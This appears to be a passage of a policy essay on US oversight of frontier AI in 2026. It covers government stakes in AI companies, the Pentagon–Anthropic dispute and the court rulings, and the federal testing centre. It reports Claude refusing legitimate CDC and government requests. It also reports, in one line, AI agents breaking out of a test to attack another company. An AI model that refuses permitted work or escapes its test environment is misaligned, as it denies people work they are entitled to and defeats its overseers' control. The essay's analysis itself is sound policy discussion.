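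An earlier study of water utilities (Wallsten and Kosec, 2008) concluded that compliance differed little between public and private systems once other factors were held equal. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the study's results do include several differences and broadly agree with their own. The disagreement is partly about how large a difference must be to matter.

Konisky and Teodoro think public managers find it harder than private ones to pay for compliance. A private company can often pass the cost on to its customers, while a city has to win political support for higher charges. Punishment also works less well on a public body. A fine takes money from the people the regulator is supposed to protect, and no regulator can realistically close a town's only waterworks. Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of administrative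 and court battles over environmental limits on its Tellico Dam, then got Congress to exempt the dam.

Most of these reasons wouldn't apply to an AI company in which the state held 5%. It would still have private owners who wanted profits, and it could raise its prices. If a regulator fined it $1 billion, the state's share of the loss would be only $50 million. Local governments owned most of the public facilities in the study, while state and federal regulators enforced the law, so the regulators usually had no financial interest in going easy on the facilities.

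Punishment could be politically difficult in AI too, though. Regulators may hesitate to penalise an organisation whose services they need or whose allies can overrule them. If the Pentagon can't easily replace a model, it depends on the company that makes it somewhat as a town depends on its only waterworks, even if the government owns no part of that company. The study is therefore more relevant to the danger of depending on an AI company than to that of owning a few of its shares.

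### What the government owns

The Trump administration had taken stakes in 41 companies by early December 2026, according to a Cato count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The Wall Street Journal counted 43 deals involving shares or warrants (rights to buy shares later) in an article republished by Mint, *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

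The biggest is the US government's stake in Intel. In August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. Days later he announced that the government would take about 10% of the company, and said he had suggested it to Tan, who agreed. The stake is 9.9%, for $8.9 billion. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) explains that $5.7 billion came from subsidies already awarded but not paid, and the rest from a programme to make secure chips.

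The deal made the government Intel's largest single shareholder, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* (2026). Mint reports that the stake's value peaked at $61 billion and later fell to about $41 billion. The stake gives officials a reason to favour Intel over its competitors when they award subsidies, buy computers or write export rules. Tad DeHaven of Cato told CBS News that the problem begins when "the referee now has a personal stake in the teams". Owning part of a chip maker gives officials no direct reason, however, to be lenient about model safety.

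It isn't even clear which official would be responsible for preventing that. Several departments have made their own deals, and Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations told the Journal that there are "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer". The Commerce Department, which provided the money for Intel, also administers export controls and houses the AI testing centre.

In late November Trump said it was "probably not too late" for the government to take a stake in Nvidia, whose chips train many frontier models. He had not raised the idea with the company. A stake in Nvidia would create a sharper conflict than the government's stake in Intel does, because the government's export decisions determine how much Nvidia can sell in China.

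### A share of chip sales to China

The government already has a financial interest in some AI chip sales to China. Mint's *Maybe I should do it* (2026) reports that, under a January 2026 licensing rule, the government approves sales of certain AI chips case by case and takes an estimated 15–20% of the proceeds.

Suppose a company asks for permission to sell $10 billion of chips, and the government would take 15% of the revenue. The government gets $1.5 billion if officials approve the sale and nothing if they decide it's too dangerous. This income depends directly on a security decision, whereas a safety finding would affect the value of a government shareholding only through how investors react.

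The incentive may be weaker than it looks. The money goes to the Treasury rather than to the licensing officials' own budgets, much as most offshore royalties did not go to the agency that inspected the rigs. The charge also makes each sale less profitable, so companies may sell fewer chips than they would under a free licence. But a president who wants the revenue can pressure the officials who decide, and outsiders will find it harder to believe that an approval was based only on security.

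Officials' own investments can create a conflict even where the government owns nothing. Federal criminal law bars most executive officials from working on matters that affect their personal finances, unless they obtain an exemption such as a written waiver. They can get a waiver if their financial interest is found to be too small to affect their judgement. An official with a waiver keeps both the investment and the work, so the conflict remains. The ban doesn't apply to the president. CBS News reports that Trump holds tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, and IBTimes UK says his latest disclosure lists purchases of up to $265,000 and sales of up to $15,000 in September 2026. The White House says that independent institutions manage his investments and that neither he nor his family directs them. The disclosure doesn't show that he chose the trades or used government information.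 Even if others manage the shares, he still gains if one of his policies raises their price.

### The talks about OpenAI

A government stake in OpenAI would affect oversight of frontier AI much more directly than the one in Intel. Sam Altman first proposed the idea to the administration in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*. In April 2026, OpenAI published a proposal for a "public wealth fund" that would invest in AI and pay the returns to citizens. Trump confirmed in June that he was discussing arrangements to make the public a partner in AI companies.

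According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, OpenAI would donate 1% to 5% of its shares to the government, so taxpayers wouldn't have to buy them. In July the Financial Times reported that Altman had discussed 5%, and that he wanted every leading American developer to put the same proportion of its shares into a common fund. The model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays dividends to residents. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* relays that report and adds that the talks were still "conceptual" and that the plan might need an Act of Congress. Anthropic was reportedly not in talks about donating shares.

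The talks don't seem to have produced a deal. In late November, Mint still described the stake only as something Altman had discussed in July.

### What a 5% stake would do

A 5% government stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation reported in July. If a new safety rule cut the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose $4.26 billion on paper. That is 426 times the $10 million a year it spends on its testing centre.

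This comparison exaggerates how much a stake changes the government's incentives, because the government already shares in companies' profits by taxing them. The federal corporate tax rate is 21%, so if a rule costs a profitable company $100, the government can expect to lose about $21 in tax. With a 5% stake, it would also lose 5% of the remaining $79, or about $4. The stake would therefore increase its financial interest by less than a fifth.

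But a stake could influence officials more than its size suggests. Few officials follow what a particular company will pay in tax, whereas the price of listed shares changes every day, and those who negotiated the deal will want to show a profit. A visible result like a rising share price can draw attention away from safety.

Owners also have some reason to want safe products. Suppose the rule that cuts OpenAI's value by a tenth also prevents a 25% chance of an accident that would halve it. On average, the rule saves 12.5% of the company's value, more than the 10% it takes away, so shareholders, including the government, gain overall. The conflict is worst when the harm falls on other people. If criminals use a model to attack a hospital and the company loses few customers, a safety rule could be well worth its cost to the country and still lose the fund money.

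Altman's plan for a common fund would reduce one form of favouritism. If the government owned part of OpenAI alone, it would gain when customers left a rival for OpenAI. If it owned 5% of every leading developer, customers switching between them would make little difference to the fund's total value. But a strict rule for the whole industry would hurt all the fund's holdings. A common fund might make the government treat companies more equally but also make it more reluctant to regulate any of them. The government would also have a reason to be harder on Anthropic if Anthropic stayed out of the fund.

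### Why the public might still want a share

Altman argues that public ownership is the best way to share the profits from AI. The case is strongest for people who own no shares, since they would gain from the industry's growth without first having to save money to invest. A government could instead tax AI companies and distribute the money, but a future Congress might find it easier to cut those payments than to take back assets people regard as theirs.

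The payments would be small at first. The $42.6 billion stake comes to about $125 for each American, and if the fund paid out 4% a year, each would get about $5 a year. Few voters would oppose a safety rule to protect $5, but the payments could become large enough to sway them if several companies contributed and their value grew quickly.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own 50% of the leading AI companies. His bill would require OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others to pay a one-time tax in shares, and would give the government votes and seats on their boards. Its representatives could then block decisions they thought dangerous and see problems from inside the companies. This would be an advantage because the government now relies largely on voluntary access.

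However, a Congress willing to pass the Sanders bill could also pass a safety law without taking a stake in the industry. If the government owned half of OpenAI, its paper loss from the rule in the example would rise to $42.6 billion. Konisky and Teodoro's results would also become more relevant, because the company would begin to resemble a public body with powerful allies. The government might feel obliged to rescue the company if it ran out of money, and critics worry about a bailout even under the 5% proposal.

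### Keeping the investor away from the overseer

A passive stake avoids some of these problems. Intel disclosed in a filing that the government has no board seat and no governance or information rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. An AI fund could use the same terms, with managers who don't take orders from the officials responsible for AI policy. The government would then have no votes to use in pressing a company for unrelated political favours, but it would also give up the view inside the company that makes Sanders's plan attractive.

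The government would also need to keep the fund's managers away from the testing centre. The centre's staff might learn of a serious fault in a model weeks before investors do, and if the fund sold its shares on that information, it would be cheating the buyers. Trump joked in November that the Justice Department might sue the government for insider trading if it invested in Nvidia, but this is a practical problem for a government that tests a company's products in confidence.

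A government that gives up its votes still has an interest in the share price. The fund could reduce that interest by gradually selling the donated shares and investing more widely, as OpenAI's proposal for "diversified, long-term assets" would partly allow. If AI developers made up only 10% of the fund, a rule that cut their value by 10% would cost the fund 1% of its total value. The public would keep the value of the original gift but give up some of the future gains from AI, which were the main reason for creating the fund.

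Congress authorised the 2008 bank rescue, but it hasn't approved the current investment programme as a whole. Democrats, who will control Congress in 2027, have complained that no safeguards prevent the stakes from influencing permits and other regulatory decisions. If Congress creates an AI fund, it could require the managers to publish their holdings and any contact with safety officials, so that outsiders could check whether those officials had treated the fund's companies differently from others.

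## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

A government can put heavy pressure on an AI company without owning any of it. In early 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut it off from all federal business. The lawsuits that followed put emails, memos and sworn statements on the public record, so outsiders can follow this negotiation much more closely than the Pentagon's dealings with other AI companies.

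### What the Pentagon was buying

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California heard one of the two lawsuits and set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it to support Top Secret projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company the two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

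Anthropic's terms gave military users more freedom than ordinary customers, and allowed them to conduct offensive cyber operations and analyze foreign intelligence. But the terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

These two limits were only promises. Anthropic couldn't see what military users asked Claude, and it couldn't change or shut down a model already running on Pentagon systems. Claude Gov scored each request for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. If an officer had broken the terms, the company might never have found out.

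The Pentagon was also providing some of the oversight that supporters of governing AI through purchasing hope for from a buyer. It worked with outside cloud companies to test every new Claude model before using it, with prompts that imitated real work. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised the tests. Being a customer probably made the government a better overseer in this respect.

### "All lawful uses"

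In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's hub for commercial models. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. It seems to have made these concessions before anyone threatened it, so ordinary bargaining power was enough to remove most of the limits.

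Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the remaining two limits in emails to Emil Michael. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law had never addressed. If an agency may lawfully buy records of where people's phones have been, human analysts might have time to study a few hundred people, but an AI model could profile millions. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would not prevent that.

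The Pentagon has said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the limits would have made little immediate difference, and the dispute was mostly about who would decide on such uses in future. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December meeting that it would need to call them in real time to get an exception. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

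Both sides also argued in public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms in all its AI contracts.

They met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats conflicted, because the designation would treat Claude as too dangerous to keep using, while invoking the Act would treat it as essential.

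### The rupture

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

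Agencies with no part in the dispute obeyed within days. The Treasury and the State Department cancelled their use of Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise it.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws. Lin reviewed one of the designations and found that the only analysis behind it was a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Pentagon regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to make this assessment, but Michael said that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office that job for AI.

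Michael was therefore negotiating with Anthropic while also judging whether it was a threat to national security. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract: "I think we are very close here." He may have believed what he wrote in the memo. But a negotiator is a poor choice to judge whether the other side can be trusted, and the regulation would have given that task to somebody else.

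### What rivals accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the "safety layer" in that deal "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, and outsiders can't check his claim without the full text of the deal, even for the surveillance wording that OpenAI added later.

The companies that joined the Pentagon's classified networks in May also accepted "lawful operational use." The limits of only one agreement have been reported: human oversight and respect for constitutional rights. These are looser than Anthropic's terms, because human oversight could mean that an officer watches a weapon choose its own targets, and the government already has to respect the Constitution.

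It is still hard to say whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's terms protect people better. Anthropic had two clear prohibitions but no way to enforce them during an operation. If OpenAI controls its technical safeguards, as it says, and can keep them running over the Pentagon's objections, its vaguer terms may prevent more misuse.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Her reasoning depends partly on whether the government was acting as a buyer or as a sovereign. Courts give the government extra freedom to respond to what its contractors say, because a buyer has to manage the people who work for it. Lin decided that the government had lost this freedom by going far beyond ending a contract. It had barred Anthropic from every agency and told private companies to shun it, which only a sovereign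 can do. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the more lenient test for the government as a buyer.

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway. Michael damaged the government's case by writing in his memo that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because the company was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also pointed out that officials had recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public, and that the government later discussed working with the company on Mythos, a newer model.

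The government replied that Amodei had talked about AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the government acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Lin answered that the military had worked under the same two limits for two years without treating them as a danger. This point is weaker than her others because a buyer can change its requirements.

The technical case against Anthropic also changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March, Michael told the court that the company might shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic then showed that it had no way to do this, and a week later Michael discussed only the danger of future updates. Lin found that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model and can test it first.

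Lin held that the law at issue covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier that openly insists on its terms. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic. Anthropic lost one of its broader arguments, that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon is free to buy its AI from another supplier.

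### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The Pentagon issued the second designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. As Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, challenges under that law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore had to litigate in two courts at once. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*, the judges gave less weight to one company's financial losses than to the danger of a court managing the Pentagon's AI purchases during a war.

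On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add a malicious function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. In the majority's view, Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The two judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant, because the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

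The majority's practical worry was that Claude might refuse at a critical moment. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

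Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the Act to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

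### How both rulings can stand

| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the 2018 Act |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Catch-all wording | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Measures under review | Trump's order, Hegseth's order to contractors and one designation | The other designation |
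| Free speech | The government retaliated against public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice and a chance to respond | Anthropic should have had both before the government acted | Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |
| Result | Anthropic won most of its claims | The Pentagon won |

The difference in wording explains much of this. A company's openly announced restriction may not be subversion by an adversary, but it can still be manipulation by "any person". The D.C. majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, and it did not need to decide whether the government-wide ban was lawful. For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it, but other agencies may use Claude and contractors may use it for other customers.

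Differences in wording between the two statutes can't explain why the courts disagreed about free speech, because the same officials made both designations on the same day. Some evidence favours the D.C. majority. Hegseth made his threat on 24 February, two days before Amodei publicly refused, and tied it to the contract term. Michael's memo favours Lin, because in it he treated the company's public statements as part of the danger. Both the contract dispute and the public criticism probably motivated officials. Without the criticism, the Pentagon might well still have removed Claude from its own systems, but Trump seems less likely to have banned it at the Treasury.

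The courts also emphasised different facts about the technology. Lin focused on the fact that Anthropic could do nothing to a model after delivery, while the majority was concerned with what the company trains into a model beforehand. For example, the California record includes a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem, so the incident is weak evidence about Claude Gov. But it shows that a safeguard can obstruct legitimate government work. Testing should catch most such refusals before a model goes into service, though no set of tests can cover every situation that might come up in a war.

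Neither case is over. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach any government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In California, the government had already appealed against Lin's temporary order from March, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government was likely to appeal against her August ruling too.

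### Who should set the limits?

The government's best argument is about democracy, since voters can remove a president who misuses the army but can't remove Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. If every AI supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, a commander would have to remember which rules applied to which system, and might have to argue with a company about whether an operation counted as "mass" surveillance. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to it becoming part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

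This is a strong reason for the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to call the company a security risk, especially as Amodei had offered to help with the switch. The government's lawyers argued that ending its own contracts wouldn't be enough, because Claude also reaches the Pentagon inside other companies' products. That is a real problem, but Michael didn't mention it in his memo. The Pentagon can also tell its contractors which tools to use without designating any company a supply chain risk, as the Justice Department acknowledged in the California case, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

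Anthropic's best argument is that a buyer needs suppliers to be honest about what their products can't do. If a parachute maker tells the army that its parachute isn't safe for very heavy loads, the army can ignore the warning or buy a different parachute. But if the army brands the company a saboteur, the next manufacturer may keep quiet about its own product's limits.

The comparison works well for autonomous weapons, because Anthropic was making a claim about Claude's reliability. It works less well for surveillance, because the company was partly saying that the law was too weak, which is ultimately for Congress to decide. However, a company can refuse to take part in something it considers wrong without deciding the question for everyone else, as long as the government can buy elsewhere.

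### What other developers may learn

The designation hurt Anthropic's business. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's measures. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Contractors' trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

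Other developers can see these consequences, but the idea that they will weaken their safeguards as a result is conjecture. Their agreements with the Pentagon are poor evidence for it, because some of them might have accepted Hegseth's terms anyway. He said before the designation that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. The government's response also did not silence the industry. The docket published in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from four technology trade groups and from employees of OpenAI and Google, who signed in a personal capacity.

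If the D.C. Circuit's ruling survives, cautious AI companies might publish less about what their models refuse to do, because the majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude. The Pentagon would then know less about the unexpected refusals it fears. The ruling could also affect companies that accepted "all lawful uses", such as OpenAI, whose technical safeguards might count as manipulation too if a future defence secretary objected to them.

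A developer could respond by making a separate military model with fewer restrictions, or by not selling to the Pentagon at all. Anthropic could afford to refuse partly because most of its potential customers are private, and the government's lawyers pointed out that its revenue kept growing after Lin's first order. A start-up that depended on defence contracts would find it much harder to hold out until a court ruled.

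## How American oversight of frontier AI has worked under a policy of dominance

An AI company can avoid the Pentagon's terms by not selling to it, but other agencies still have power over the company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two new Anthropic models offline on national security grounds, and it fully lifted the order 18 days later. The order is hard to reconcile with the common criticism that the Trump administration is too eager to beat China to restrain American AI companies. But most of the administration's policy documents support that criticism, and so does the condition of the government's own testing centre.

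### From safety institute to standards centre

The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the AI Safety Institute in the same week that President Biden signed a wide-ranging executive order on AI. The institute became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency. It was to help develop standards for testing AI models and give researchers places to "evaluate emerging AI risks and address known impacts". Biden's officials also wanted America to lead, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of making the country "a global leader on innovative, safe, and responsible AI".

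In June 2025 her successor, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a new mission. He complained in the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

| | Safety institute, 2023 | Standards centre, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to study | "Emerging AI risks" and "known impacts" | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons |
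| Outside partners | Universities, companies, civil society and other governments | AI developers and evaluators, through voluntary agreements |
| Foreign governments | Cooperation with similar institutes in allied countries | Guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation |
| Standards | Safety, security and testing, and ways to authenticate AI-generated content | Voluntary standards for industry, and "US dominance" of international ones |
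| Rivals' models | No specific task | Testing their abilities, security flaws and possible foreign influence |

In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Paulo Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a sign that priorities were shifting from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie was less concerned, and in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name".

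The centre kept its testing role under the new mission, but it also acquired a promotional duty that could conflict with testing. Publishing a report of a serious fault in an American model would make that duty harder to carry out, because a foreign government that wanted to regulate the model could cite the report.

The limit to "demonstrable" risks keeps a small staff working on dangers they can measure, but some dangers become demonstrable only when they happen. In June 2025 many people would have called it speculative to worry about AI agents breaking out of a test and attacking another company, but OpenAI's agents did that to Hugging Face 13 months later.

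### The race in official documents

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which begins, "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." The administration's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, online in October 2026, describes the same race and adds, "We intend to win it."

Much of the White House's plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), is about removing obstacles to AI. The White House wanted agencies to revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hindered AI. It also wanted a review of every FTC investigation begun under Biden, to check whether any rested on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". Officials were also to look for finished cases whose orders they might try to relax.

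The same plan contains some serious safety work. It acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and proposes research to change that. It gives the testing centre a part in at least ten projects, including tests of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025), written for the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, praised the section on these tests but said the plan's value would depend on how officials carried it out.

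The White House justified the tests partly by arguing that, because America leads the race, the dangers in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what its adversaries will soon have. This is a good reason to study the models but a weaker one to restrain the companies that make them. If officials mainly want to know what China will be able to do next year, the testers' job is done once the intelligence agencies have the results, even if the American company never fixes its model.

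### Keeping the states out

State governments could have filled some of the gap in federal oversight, but in December 2025 Trump signed an order to limit state regulation of AI. "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation," he wrote in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had to list the most onerous laws, and states on the list would lose some federal broadband money. So the department that tests frontier models also had to decide which states were regulating AI too heavily.

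There is a reasonable case for national rules. A frontier model is the same product in Texas and New York, and 50 different sets of rules would be hardest on small companies. But Trump moved against state laws before any national standard existed. He also told the Federal Communications Commission only to begin considering a national disclosure rule for AI models.

In March 2026 the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* set out what the national standard should contain. It advised Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards. It also said that states should not regulate AI development or penalise developers when somebody else uses their models illegally. Its only request on the dangers of frontier models was that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand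 them and make plans to deal with any concerns, partly by consulting the developers.

Laura MacCleery, who has worked on car and food safety rules for 25 years, called the White House's plan to override state AI laws "preemption as a weapon". In *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (2026), she compared it with the tactics of the tobacco and gun industries, which complain about a patchwork of state laws and then make sure that the federal replacement does very little. She exaggerated in saying that the White House wanted to override every state law on AI, since states could still have enforced their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children. Her criticism is much stronger for frontier AI, where the White House wanted to stop states from regulating and proposed no binding safety rule to replace theirs.

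The White House recommended one limit on federal power. It asked Congress to stop officials from pressing AI companies to change content for partisan reasons, and to give people a remedy if officials did so. It did not ask for similar protection for companies that the government ordered to withdraw a model, as it ordered Anthropic to do three months later.

### The testing centre in late 2026

These documents left the small testing centre, now called CAISSI, with a great deal to do. The centre still had no permanent head in November 2026, when the Associated Press reported that the head of NIST was its acting director.

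If each specialist cost $400,000 a year, including computing and office costs, the centre's $10 million budget would pay for 25 people. Testing is also getting harder. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only the final result, such as whether an AI system had booked the right flight. An agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way, so testers now need to check every step. There is no standard way to do this, even for simple tasks.

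Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what government testing is for if American companies hire outside evaluators, as they increasingly do. One answer is that a company can limit what its hired evaluators see or stop using them, but could not do this to a government tester with a legal right of access. CAISI has no such right under its agreements with developers, which are voluntary, so it also depends on their goodwill.

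Reporting informally to the White House might bring the centre more money, and the centre may have had an innocent reason to stop publishing its evaluations. A detailed report on how a model breaks into computer networks would help criminals. In 2025 Lutnick put the centre in charge of unclassified tests only, and in June 2026 Trump asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to lead a classified assessment of models' cyber abilities. Some of the most sensitive work may have moved to the NSA.

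This could explain why the centre doesn't publish its methods, but not why the public can't learn which models the government has tested or whether it found a serious problem. Federal researchers who crash-test cars, by contrast, share their data with the public.

### A voluntary system for advanced models

Trump had nearly signed that June order on 21 May. He changed his mind hours before the signing event, reportedly after David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI adviser, raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The worry was that the order could make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

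Trump signed an order privately on 2 June. BGR calls the final version "scaled-back", but Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, says it was nearly identical to the draft. The people worried about competition won a 12-day delay and, if BGR is right, also weakened the government's main plan for testing new models before release.

The order appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave officials 60 days to set up a system that works roughly like this:

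1. Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack or defend computer networks.
2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether its new model qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the two sides can choose those partners together.

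All of this is voluntary for the developer. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised a compulsory licence or permit for new models. The White House also said on social media that it was not overseeing AI models (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*).

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the government was nevertheless building a substantial system to examine models before release. A developer might find it awkward to refuse an NSA request for early access, particularly if it wanted government contracts.

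The NSA is well placed to judge the danger because it probably knows more about cyberattacks than any other part of the government. But it belongs to the Pentagon, which buys frontier models, and its work includes breaking into foreign computer systems. It might therefore want to use a model that can find unknown flaws in software, even though it should also warn about the danger of such a model.

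The system also covers only cyber abilities. A model that was no better than its rivals at hacking but much better at helping someone make a biological weapon wouldn't qualify. The Commerce Department had only a consulting role, through the head of NIST, and Trump didn't mention the testing centre by name.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week after Trump signed the order, when officials still had more than seven weeks to design the voluntary system. Both products used the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public, and its filters sent risky questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older, less capable model. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic removed some of these safeguards from Mythos and limited access to a small group of cyber experts and infrastructure companies.

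On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. According to The Indian Express, the ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly check which customers were American.

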